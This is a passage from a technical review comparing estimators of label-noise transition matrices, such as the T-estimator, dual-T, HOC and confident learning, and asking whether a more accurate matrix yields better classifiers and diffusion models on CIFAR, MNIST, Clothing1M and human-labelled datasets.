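| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 50 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
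| CIFAR-10, 40% pair-flip | 40 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 19.4 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 50 | 48.6 | 31.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair-flip | 40 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 29.5 |

In every row except MNIST with symmetric noise, the T-estimator scored within three points of the no-noise guess because it returned almost the identity matrix. Its perfect score on clean data comes from the same behaviour and deserves little credit, since a method that always reports no noise would also score perfectly there.

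Dual-T had lower error than the T-estimator in all 15 combinations of dataset and noise. In the three CIFAR-10 settings not in the table, Dual-T's errors were 16.8, 4.6 and 8.8 points, against 41.7, 35.6 and 45.5 for the T-estimator. Dual-T had higher error only on the three clean datasets, where its predicted classes mix some images from different true classes.

These results partly provide the ablation that a reviewer of *Dual T* requested. When the T-estimator's matrix is almost the identity, multiplying the counted table by it changes almost nothing, so dual-T's score is essentially that of the counted table alone. The experiment therefore shows that counting labels by predicted class is far better than reading probabilities off an overconfident network, but it gives no evidence that the multiplication helps. It also can't show the bias that dual-T has with well-calibrated probabilities,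 because none of these networks seems to have been close to well calibrated.

On CIFAR-100, the cause of dual-T's error depends on the noise. Under symmetric noise, chance alone would produce an error of about 14 points, because each wrong label is expected only two or three times per class. That accounts for most of the 17.1. Under pair-flip noise, chance explains only about 2 of the 33.3 points, so the network's predicted classes must be at fault. They could fail in two ways:

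- The network memorized flipped labels. If it agreed with the recorded label for most mislabelled images, the counted table would show too little noise. A flip rate of 7% instead of 40% would give this error.
- The network confused each class with the one that flips into it. If about 55% of the images in each predicted class came from that other class, the counts would be off by the same amount, and the table would show too much noise.

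Both failures are more likely with pair-flip noise than with symmetric noise, because pair-flip noise leaves the correct label only 20 percentage points ahead of the wrong one. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two failures.

T-Revision's results fit the earlier estimate that its training steps can move an entry by only a few hundredths. Under symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the off-diagonal entries are about 0.005, and revision lowered the error from 48.6 to 31.6 points. Under pair-flip noise, one off-diagonal entry in each row is 0.4, and revision hardly changed the error on any dataset.

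### Starting points and the joint methods

On noisy labels, the joint methods produced the lowest errors in the table and also some of the highest. On CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise, the gradient version was off by 1.6 points, compared with 19.4 for dual-T. On MNIST with the same noise, the gradient version was off by 39.3 points, no better than assuming no noise, compared with 3.9 for dual-T.

These errors depend partly on each method's starting matrix. The gradient version starts with 0.5 on the diagonal and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels, which is the true matrix for 50% symmetric noise. Its 13.1-point error on CIFAR-100 therefore measures how far training moved the matrix away from the true one, and its lower error than dual-T's there is weak evidence that it can find the true matrix from a different start. The counting version starts with the identity, which is the true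 matrix for clean data. On clean CIFAR-100 it ended 22 points away, so it estimated that more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, although Zhang and colleagues had added no noise.

The joint approach beat dual-T in 13 of the 15 noisy settings if we take the better of its two versions in each setting. An analyst who has only noisy labels can't make that choice, because it requires the true matrix. When the version was fixed in advance, the gradient version beat dual-T in 8 settings and the counting version in 10. Zhang and colleagues did not tune their methods to each matrix, however. They chose the starting points and other hyperparameters in a small preliminary experiment and kept them the same for all kinds of noise.

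The results also vary between runs. On MNIST with two-way confusion between neighbours, the gradient version's error averaged 14.1 points over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2, while dual-T's averaged 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

### Counting in a selected region

De Juan and colleagues compared their two algorithms with the T-estimator at the 97th percentile, but not with dual-T or any joint method. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST, Letter, and Satellite, a set of 6,435 examples with 36 features and six classes. They ran both a flexible classifier (a neural network for MNIST, random forests for Letter and Satellite) and a logistic regression on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where they fitted a logistic regression to features from a large pretrained network.

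The experiments used three kinds of noise. The first is 20% symmetric noise, and the second is 45% flip noise, in which class 1 flips into class 2 and every other class into the one before it. In the third, each class has its own noise rate, drawn at random between 0 and 50%, and spreads its errors evenly over the other labels. Each cell below gives the errors, in points, of the T-estimator, the threshold algorithm and the cost-based algorithm, in that order. The first two columns average five runs and the last averages 20.

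| Dataset and classifier | 20% symmetric | 45% flip | Random rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-noise guess | 20 | 45 | 25 on average |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 4.5 / 4.0 / 3.0 | 14.5 / 18.0 / 7.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 / 3.0 |
| MNIST, neural network | 5.0 / 4.0 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 16.5 / 4.0 | 5.5 / 4.0 / 2.5 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 8.0 / 3.5 / 6.0 | 11.5 / 16.5 / 18.5 | 8.5 / 4.0 / 5.5 |
| Letter, random forest | 57.2 / 6.5 / 7.8 | 59.8 / 18.2 / 18.2 | 53.3 / 7.8 / 9.1 |
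| Letter, logistic regression | 61.1 / 27.3 / 37.7 | 62.4 / 40.3 / 50.7 | 58.5 / 27.3 / 37.7 |
| Satellite, random forest | 6.6 / 5.7 / 6.3 | 11.7 / 13.2 / 13.5 | 6.3 / 6.0 / 6.3 |
| Satellite, logistic regression | 20.1 / 20.4 / 25.5 | 25.5 / 19.8 / 24.9 | 30.6 / 20.4 / 26.7 |

Under symmetric noise and random rates, the counting algorithms usually had lower error than the T-estimator, but the gaps were mostly a few points except on Letter. Every method had higher error under flip noise, where the T-estimator beat the threshold algorithm in four of the seven rows. In two of those rows, MNIST with logistic regression and Satellite with random forests, it beat both counting algorithms. The MNIST gap is much larger than the variation between runs, but the Satellite gap is not, since the T-estimator's error there had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

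The threshold algorithm has trouble with flip noise, the weakness that the multiplier C_T describes. For most classes, an error of 18 points on CIFAR-10 would arise if about a third of the accepted images belonged to the class that flips into the target class. That mixture lowers the share of the target label by only about three points, from 55% to 52%, and the share varies by about that much through chance alone in a group of 300 images, which is as few as the algorithm may accept. The cost-based algorithm did much better on CIFAR-10, with an error of 7.5 points, perhaps because one of its candidate costs, 0.5, places the decision exactly between the two classes.

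The T-estimator scores worse than the no-noise guess in all six Letter cells. An estimate that understates the noise can't do worse than that guess, so the estimated matrices must greatly overstate it. A likely reason is the 97th-percentile rule, which skips the 600 examples with the highest probability of the label. Letter has only about 770 examples per class, so the selected example sits near the bottom of its class, or outside it if the classifier makes a few mistakes. Patrini and colleagues had already dropped the percentile on CIFAR-100, where the same thing happens. A T-estimator that used the maximum might have done much better on Letter, so these rows can't show how much of the gap is due to counting.

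The logistic regression results show how much the counting algorithms depend on a good classifier. On Letter with 20% symmetric noise, both algorithms did worse than the no-noise guess, and on Satellite no method beat it. An accurate classifier is easier to get than accurate probabilities, but a linear model on these features apparently wasn't accurate enough.

### The same dataset with two kinds of network

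The T-estimator failed almost completely on CIFAR-10 in one set of experiments and did reasonably well in the other. Because the noise rates differ, the fairest comparison is between the estimator's error and the error from assuming no noise in each experiment.

| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Noise | No-noise guess | T-estimator | Counting estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the noisy images, Zhang and colleagues | 50% symmetric | 50 | 47.6 | 3.0 (dual-T) |
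| Same | 40% pair-flip | 40 | 39.1 | 19.4 (dual-T) |
| Logistic regression on pretrained features, de Juan and colleagues | 20% symmetric | 20 | 4.5 | 3.0 (cost-based) |
| Same | 45% flip | 45 | 14.5 | 7.5 (cost-based) |

The T-estimator's error was more than 95% of the no-noise error with a network trained on the noisy images. With a simple model on pretrained features, it was 23% under symmetric noise and 32% under flip noise. The classifier is the most likely explanation, because a logistic regression with about 10,000 coefficients per thousand features is much less able to fit individual labels than a deep network with millions of weights. It may not be the whole explanation, since the experiments also differ in the rule for choosing anchor points and perhaps in how long the networks trained.

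The size of counting's advantage over fitted probabilities, 45 points or 1.5, therefore seems to depend mainly on the classifier. The evidence for counting is strong when a large network is trained from scratch on noisy labels. With good pretrained features, the measured advantage is small, and dual-T has not been shown to have one in these experiments. Its product could even do harm if the simple model's probabilities are nearly right.

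### More data and more features

De Juan and colleagues also measured how the error changed with sample size, averaging 50 runs at each size. They used random forests on Letter with 50% symmetric noise and a neural network on MNIST with 20% flip noise. The errors of both counting algorithms kept falling as the sample grew, while the T-estimator's levelled off.

The experiments also include, as a reference, an oracle that no analyst could use in practice. It fits the matrix and a classifier jointly, starting from the true matrix and using features from a network trained on clean labels (for Letter) or a pretrained network (for MNIST). The counting algorithms' errors fell at a similar rate to the oracle's. Because the oracle starts from the true matrix, its results show how little error is possible, but not whether joint learning could find the matrix by itself.

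An error that levels off as the data grows is a bias, since chance errors would keep shrinking. On Letter, the percentile rule alone would produce a bias, because it skips 3% of the pool however large the pool is. On MNIST, 3% of the pool is only about 30% of a class, and most digits are easy to recognize, so the fitted probabilities are the more likely cause. The MNIST curve is therefore better evidence against fitted probabilities than the Letter curve.

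The T-estimator's error also grew with the number of features on CIFAR-10. But that test used only 5,000 training examples and a single noise rate, so it doesn't show how the estimators compare with 1,000 features and plenty of data.

### Neighbours, human labels and confident learning

Zhu and colleagues compared HOC only with T-Revision, and only under symmetric noise, so they did not test pair-flip noise, which separates the other estimators most clearly. They took HOC's features from the same network that T-Revision used before its revision step. HOC had the lower error throughout, whether T-Revision trained with the reweighted or the forward-corrected loss. Beating T-Revision is weak evidence of accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues found it was off by 43.1 points on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, while dual-T was off by 3.0.

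Their most useful measurement uses human labeling errors. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ten cents per image to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with one label each. Comparing these labels with the original ones gives a known matrix for the workers' errors. HOC's estimate had a published error of 0.097, or 4.9 points. Human errors depend partly on the image, so this result suggests that a single matrix can be estimated reasonably well even when the class-dependence assumption is only roughly true. Guessing that there is no noise would give an error equal to the workers' error rate, so judging how good 4.9 points is requires knowing that rate.

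The 300 local matrices, each estimated from about 250 images, had an average error of 5.5 points. That seems small for such small groups, and it owes much to the global matrix, which Zhu and colleagues used to fill in the local estimates. On CIFAR-10, each row is a weighted average of the local and global estimates, and the local estimate's weight is the estimated share of that class in the neighbourhood. If an estimated 10% of the nearby images are cats, the cats' row is 90% global estimate.

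Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 with randomly generated matrices and 20%, 40% or 70% wrong labels. They also varied how many off-diagonal entries were zero, which changes how concentrated the noise is on a few pairs of classes and covers a wider range of patterns than the usual symmetric and pair-flip noise. But instead of T, they scored the joint table, which gives the probability of each combination of clean class and noisy label. With ten equally common classes, its entries are a tenth of those of T, so the average error per entry looks ten times smaller. Half the summed absolute error of the joint table equals the average total variation only if the estimated class frequencies are also correct.

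The confident learning experiments compared its class-specific thresholds with a plain count by predicted class, which is the dual-T estimator's counted table computed on examples the network had not trained on. This comparison can show whether the thresholds improve on that count. Confident learning, HOC and the region-based algorithms were each tested against a different baseline, on different networks and noise, so these experiments can't be used to rank them against one another or against dual-T.

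## Whether a more accurate matrix gives a better classifier

In the published experiments, replacing a very bad matrix with a fairly good one usually raised the classifier's accuracy, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. Further improvements to the matrix helped much less, and in some experiments a network trained with the true matrix did worse than one trained with an estimate.

### Forward correction and reweighting

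Let f_i(x) be the network's estimate of the probability that example x belongs to clean class i, and let j be the recorded label. Forward correction, the loss correction of Patrini and colleagues, uses this loss:

loss = −log Σ_i T_ij · f_i(x).

Reweighting multiplies the ordinary cross-entropy by a weight, shown in square brackets:

loss = [f_j(x) / Σ_i T_ij · f_i(x)] · (−log f_j(x)).

Suppose the network outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a photograph of a cat, and T is the matrix with 20% noise.

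| Recorded label | Ordinary loss | Forward-corrected loss | Weight | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| "Dog" | 2.30 | 1.35 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Both methods reduce the penalty for disagreeing with a wrong label. If the estimated T is the identity matrix, meaning no noise, both give the ordinary loss and training is unchanged. Reweighting also depends on the network being trained. If the network outputs (0.5, 0.5), both weights equal 1, so reweighting has no effect until the network has learned something about the classes.

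### Swapping the estimator

*Dual T* trained classifiers with five methods that need T, first using the T-estimator's matrix and then the dual-T estimate. Forward correction, reweighting and T-Revision use the whole matrix. Co-teaching and MentorNet, which both try to select correctly labelled examples, use only its diagonal. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the T-estimator's result before the arrow and dual-T's after it.

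| Method | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 45% pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 55.9 | 46.5 |
| Forward correction | 75.4 → 78.4 | 65.3 → 69.9 | 54.7 → 55.8 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 → 79.1 | 64.2 → 73.3 | 50.2 → 52.7 |
| T-Revision | 75.7 → 80.5 | 65.7 → 73.8 | 75.1 → 77.7 |
| Co-teaching | 79.5 → 90.4 | 39.7 → 71.5 | 34.0 → 76.5 |
| MentorNet | 79.0 → 88.1 | 31.1 → 69.3 | 26.2 → 69.3 |

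Co-teaching and MentorNet gained the most, probably because they need only a noise rate. If the T-estimator gives a noise rate near zero, Co-teaching discards almost no examples, and both of its networks can memorize the wrong labels. An estimate with roughly the right diagonal fixes this, even if it puts the errors in the wrong columns. Forward correction also needs the right columns, and it gained only one point under pair-flip noise.

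Dual-T gave the higher accuracy in 55 of 60 comparisons across all four image sets. One of the other five was effectively a tie. In the remaining four, dual-T lowered the accuracy of Co-teaching and MentorNet with 50% symmetric noise on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, Co-teaching fell from 83.4% to 77.5% with dual-T, while ordinary training reached 87.2%. Discarding half of the images may hurt accuracy more than it helps when the classes are easy to learn. If dual-T also overstated the noise rate, Co-teaching would have discarded even more.

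Some methods that use no matrix did better than forward correction with either matrix. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise and 58.4% with pair-flip noise. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, it reached 47.8%, while forward correction with dual-T reached 41.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured classifier accuracy in the experiments whose matrix errors appear in the previous section. Their comparison includes generalized cross-entropy, a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels and needs no matrix.

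| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Generalized cross-entropy | T-estimator | Dual-T | Joint, gradient | Joint, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 75.7 | 83.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair-flip | 65.5 | 71.5 | 65.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 42.9 | 48.7 | 44.3 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair-flip | 44.0 | 45.3 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 45.7 | 56.0 |

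The T-estimator's accuracy is close to that of ordinary training because its matrix was close to the identity. In the second row, the accuracy gains shrink as the matrix improves. Replacing the T-estimator with dual-T cut the matrix error from 39 to 19 points and raised accuracy by 15 points. The joint method with counts cut the error to 8.5 points and raised accuracy by another 8. Its gradient version cut the error to 1.6 points but raised accuracy by only one more. The joint methods also train the classifier differently, so the matrix may not explain all of these gains.

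T-Revision's accuracy in *Dual T* does not fit this pattern. With the same initial matrix, it beat reweighting by 25 points under 45% pair-flip noise, although it changes the matrix very little. Zhang and colleagues found no such gain at 40% pair-flip noise, where T-Revision reached 65.5%, the same as ordinary training. The gain in *Dual T* may therefore come from the longer training rather than a better matrix.

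### Why a rough matrix is often enough

Accuracy depends only on the predicted class, which can be right even when the matrix is wrong. In a three-class example, class 1 flips into class 2, class 2 into class 3 and class 3 into class 1, each 45% of the time. An ambiguous image with clean posterior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) then has noisy posterior (0.365, 0.390, 0.245), so ordinary training on unlimited data predicts class 2 instead of class 1. The table shows what forward correction would recover under different assumed flip rates.

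| Assumed flip rate | Recovered clean posterior | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0.37, 0.39, 0.25) | 2 |
| 10% | (0.38, 0.39, 0.23) | 2 |
| 20% | (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) | 1 |
| 35% | (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) | 1 |
| 45% (true) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 1 |

An estimate of 20% is less than half the true rate but already gives the right class. Images whose two most probable classes are closer in probability need a more accurate estimate, so each further improvement in the matrix corrects fewer images.

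Symmetric noise shrinks the lead of the most probable class without changing which class that is, so with unlimited data, ordinary training would give the right classes without a matrix. The gains from correction under symmetric noise must therefore come from how networks learn from limited data, where memorization matters.

### The true matrix can do worse than an estimate

*Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* argues that researchers have paid too much attention to estimating T and too little to using it. Its experiments included training with the true matrix. It also introduced a third use of T, called RENT, which computes the same weights as reweighting but uses them as probabilities for drawing examples from each batch, and then trains on the drawn examples with the ordinary loss. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise,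 where ordinary training reached 46.6%:

| Matrix | Forward correction | Reweighting | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-estimator | 58.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 |
| Dual-T | 71.8 | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| True matrix | 57.4 | 58.6 | 66.8 |

With forward correction, the true matrix was 14 points worse than the dual-T estimate. This is probably because a network with enough capacity can still lower its loss by memorizing wrong labels, even when the matrix is right. For a cat labelled "dog", the corrected loss under the true matrix is 1.61 if the network is certain that the photograph shows a cat, and 0.22 if it is certain that it shows a dog. In the paper's training curves, networks with the true matrix eventually memorized the noisy labels.

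A matrix that overstates the noise weakens this incentive. The next table compares the average loss of two networks in the cats and dogs example. One treats all photographs of the same animal alike and fits the labels as well as the assumed matrix then allows, and the other memorizes every label.

| Assumed noise rate | Loss without memorization | Loss with memorization | Reduction from memorizing |
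|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% (true) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

This fits the paper's test of deliberately wrong matrices, in which the true matrix did not give the highest accuracy. The wrong matrices overstated the noise, because they moved probability from the diagonal of the true matrix to the other entries. The same effect would also help explain dual-T's results, since its estimate tends to overstate the noise. An error in the matrix can then protect against memorization, but this is a poor reason to prefer an estimator, because the amount of protection is accidental.

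The paper also reports the correlation between accuracy and matrix error across estimators. If more accurate matrices gave better classifiers, this correlation would be strongly negative. With forward correction, it was between −0.26 and 0.24 in the four CIFAR-10 settings. But some of the estimators also change the classifier's training in other ways, so matrix error is not the only difference between them that could affect accuracy.

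These experiments ran for 200 passes over the data with no early stopping, weight decay or reduction of the learning rate, which made it unusually easy for networks to memorize the noisy labels. The same researchers got higher accuracies with each method's original training settings. Under 50% symmetric noise, VolMinNet rose from 46.1% to 79.2%, dual-T from 71.8% to 74.2% and the T-estimator from 58.8% to 67.4%, although VolMinNet's original network also differs slightly. That comparison did not include the true matrix, so it is unclear whether it would still do worse than an estimate when something else prevents memorization.

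How the matrix was used mattered about as much as how well it was estimated. Under 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, switching from the T-estimator to dual-T raised the accuracy of forward correction by 13 points. Keeping the T-estimator's matrix but switching from forward correction to RENT raised accuracy by 10 points. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gains were 8 and 13 points. RENT beat forward correction in 42 of 48 comparisons.

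### Human and web labelling errors

Real label noise usually varies between images, so no single matrix is exactly right. Clothing1M, with about 38% wrong labels, is the usual test. *Dual T* reports gains of 0.2 to 0.5 points from replacing the T-estimator with dual-T in forward correction, reweighting and T-Revision, with a best result of 71.5%. The same change raised Co-teaching by 4.2 points and MentorNet by 2.6, but both remained below ordinary training, which reached 69.0%. Zhang and colleagues got 69.9% with ordinary training, 70.0% with the T-estimator, 70.7% with dual-T and 71.7% with their counting method. Differences this small are hard to tell from variation between runs, because dual-T's accuracy on this dataset had a standard deviation of one point in the RENT experiments.

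The result is clearer on CIFAR-10N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 images with labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. One version uses the majority vote of three workers, another uses one worker's label, and the "worse" version uses a wrong label whenever any worker gave one. The table shows accuracies with forward correction from the RENT experiments.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | T-estimator | Dual-T |
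|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 80.8 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17% | 75.6 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worse | 40% | 60.4 | 64.5 | 72.1 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 |

Dual-T beat ordinary training by almost 12 points on the worst human labels, so a single matrix can help even when errors depend on the image. The gain on Clothing1M was much smaller at a similar noise rate. One likely reason is that the Clothing1M network was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for only 10 passes, while the CIFAR networks started from scratch and trained for 200. The Clothing1M network therefore probably memorized fewer wrong labels, which left less for the correction to fix.

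A separate matrix for each image would be more realistic, but it has far more unknowns. In the same experiments, PDN builds each image's matrix as a weighted sum of matrices for parts of images, and BLTM trains a second network to output a matrix for each image. With forward correction on the worst human labels, PDN reached 57.5% accuracy and BLTM 65.8%, both below dual-T's 72.1% with a single matrix, so the more realistic noise model did not make up for being harder to estimate.

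### The case for ignoring the noise

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that a classifier can often do without T. Its first author is not the Zhu who developed HOC. The paper measures how informative the noisy labels are about each example. For each other class, it divides the most probable class's lead over that class in the noisy posterior by its lead in the clean posterior, then takes the smallest ratio. For a cat in the running example, this is (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0) = 0.6. If the most probable noisy label differs from the most probable clean one, the measure is zero.

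Let ε be the share of examples whose ratio falls below some chosen level. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with K classes, any method that learns only from noisy labels has a worst-case excess error of at least (1 − 1/K)·ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most ε plus a similar term. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to the best strategy in the worst case.

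In the worst case, the noise may depend on the image in any way, and no method can recover the lost examples without further assumptions. If one matrix applies to all images, some of those examples can be recovered. The ambiguous image in the pair-flip example has a ratio of zero, yet forward correction with a rough matrix finds its true class. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on the class-dependence assumption, but it does not show that T is useless where the assumption holds.

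Zhu and colleagues also work out when noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. If every example certainly belongs to one class, this happens exactly when each class's correct label is still its most common one. If the classes may overlap in any way, it is guaranteed only for symmetric noise. With ten classes, symmetric noise can affect almost 90% of the labels without changing the best classifier.

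Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training a large network from scratch does not produce that best classifier, because the network overfits the wrong labels. They instead fit a logistic regression, with no correction for label noise, to features from a network trained without the noisy labels. With features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, this method reached the following accuracies on human-labelled data. ProMix is the best earlier method in each column.

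| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.7 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression on DINOv2 features | 98.7 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

The comparison mixes two changes, because the new method both ignores the noise and uses much better features. It does show that noise can matter little once the features are good, since raising the share of wrong labels from 9% to 40% lowered accuracy by only 3 points. That agrees with an estimate by Zhu and colleagues that the most probable noisy and clean labels differ for at most about 4% of images, even in the worst version. Correction with T could recover at most those 3 points, whereas it recovered 12 for the network trained from scratch.

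In *On the Importance of Transition Matrix for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yao (2023), also the first author of *Dual T*, defends the use of T against heuristic methods, which lead many benchmarks without estimating it. Yao argues that the performance of heuristic methods can depend on how the data were generated, while the performance of methods given T does not. T can also improve the heuristics, as the Co-teaching results illustrate. But the first argument assumes that T is given, and an estimate of T depends on the data and on the classifier that produced it.

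### When the predicted class is not enough

Ignoring the noise can leave the most probable class unchanged, but it distorts the probabilities. A perfectly trained network that ignores the noise gives a probability of 0.8 to an image that is certainly a cat, which misleads anyone who needs to know how sure the classifier should be.

Label-conditional diffusion models, which learn to turn random static into an image of a requested class, have a similar problem because they have no step that picks the most probable class and discards the others. If 20% of the images labelled "cat" show dogs, a model that learns those labels accurately will draw a dog for one in five requests for a cat.

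*DELTA* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how the clean and noisy training targets are related under class-dependent label noise. At each step, the model learns a direction in which to change a partly noisy image. The direction for images labelled "cat" is an average of the directions for real cats and real dogs, each weighted by the probability of that true class given the label and the partly noisy image. For almost pure static in the running example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. As the image becomes clearer, the weight moves to the animal it shows. One way to calculate these weights is from T, because by Bayes' rule they are proportional to T_ij times the clean posterior.

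TDSM, a diffusion method from 2024, uses a transition matrix estimated in advance. DELTA estimates the weights without a matrix, using the diffusion model itself as a classifier, and adds a term that discourages memorization. Wu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. They measured class-wise FID, the distance between generated and real images of each class, where lower is better. Training on clean labels gave 9.8.

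| Method | 40% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Training that ignores the noise | 29.8 | 14.7 |
| TDSM (uses T) | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| DELTA (no T) | 13.9 | 13.2 |

Using the matrix nearly halved the distance under symmetric noise, the pattern under which a classifier needs it least. Under asymmetric noise, where labels flip to similar classes, TDSM did no better on this measure than ignoring the noise. DELTA did best in both cases, so knowing how the noise works helped here, but estimating T in advance was unnecessary.

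Label correction uses T to repair the dataset itself. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* describes CANOLA, a procedure from 2026 that alternates between estimating T and changing labels:

1. Train one network on all the data and a second on a subset whose labels are probably correct. An example first enters the subset if the first network's prediction matches its label, and later only if both networks agree with it.
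2. Estimate T_ij by adding up the second network's probabilities of class i over all examples labelled j, and dividing by the sum of those probabilities over all examples.
3. Continue training the second network on all the data, with T in its loss.
4. When the loss has stabilized, blend the network's predictions with the recorded labels, and start again with the blended labels.

Step 2 is a counting estimator in which each example can count partly towards several classes. This reduces the effect of a wrong prediction, but it also mixes the rows of T. If the second network gives every animal in the running example a probability of 0.95 for its true class, the estimate of T₁₁ is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, whereas counting by predicted class would give exactly 0.8. The subset has the opposite risk, because once a network starts to memorize, its predictions match wrong labels, and those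 examples enter the subset.

Across six image and text datasets, CANOLA removed about 25% of the label errors on average. Under severe noise, models trained on its corrected labels performed 8% to 67% better than methods that train directly on the noisy labels. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they do not show how much of the gain came from T rather than from the two networks and the gradual relabelling.
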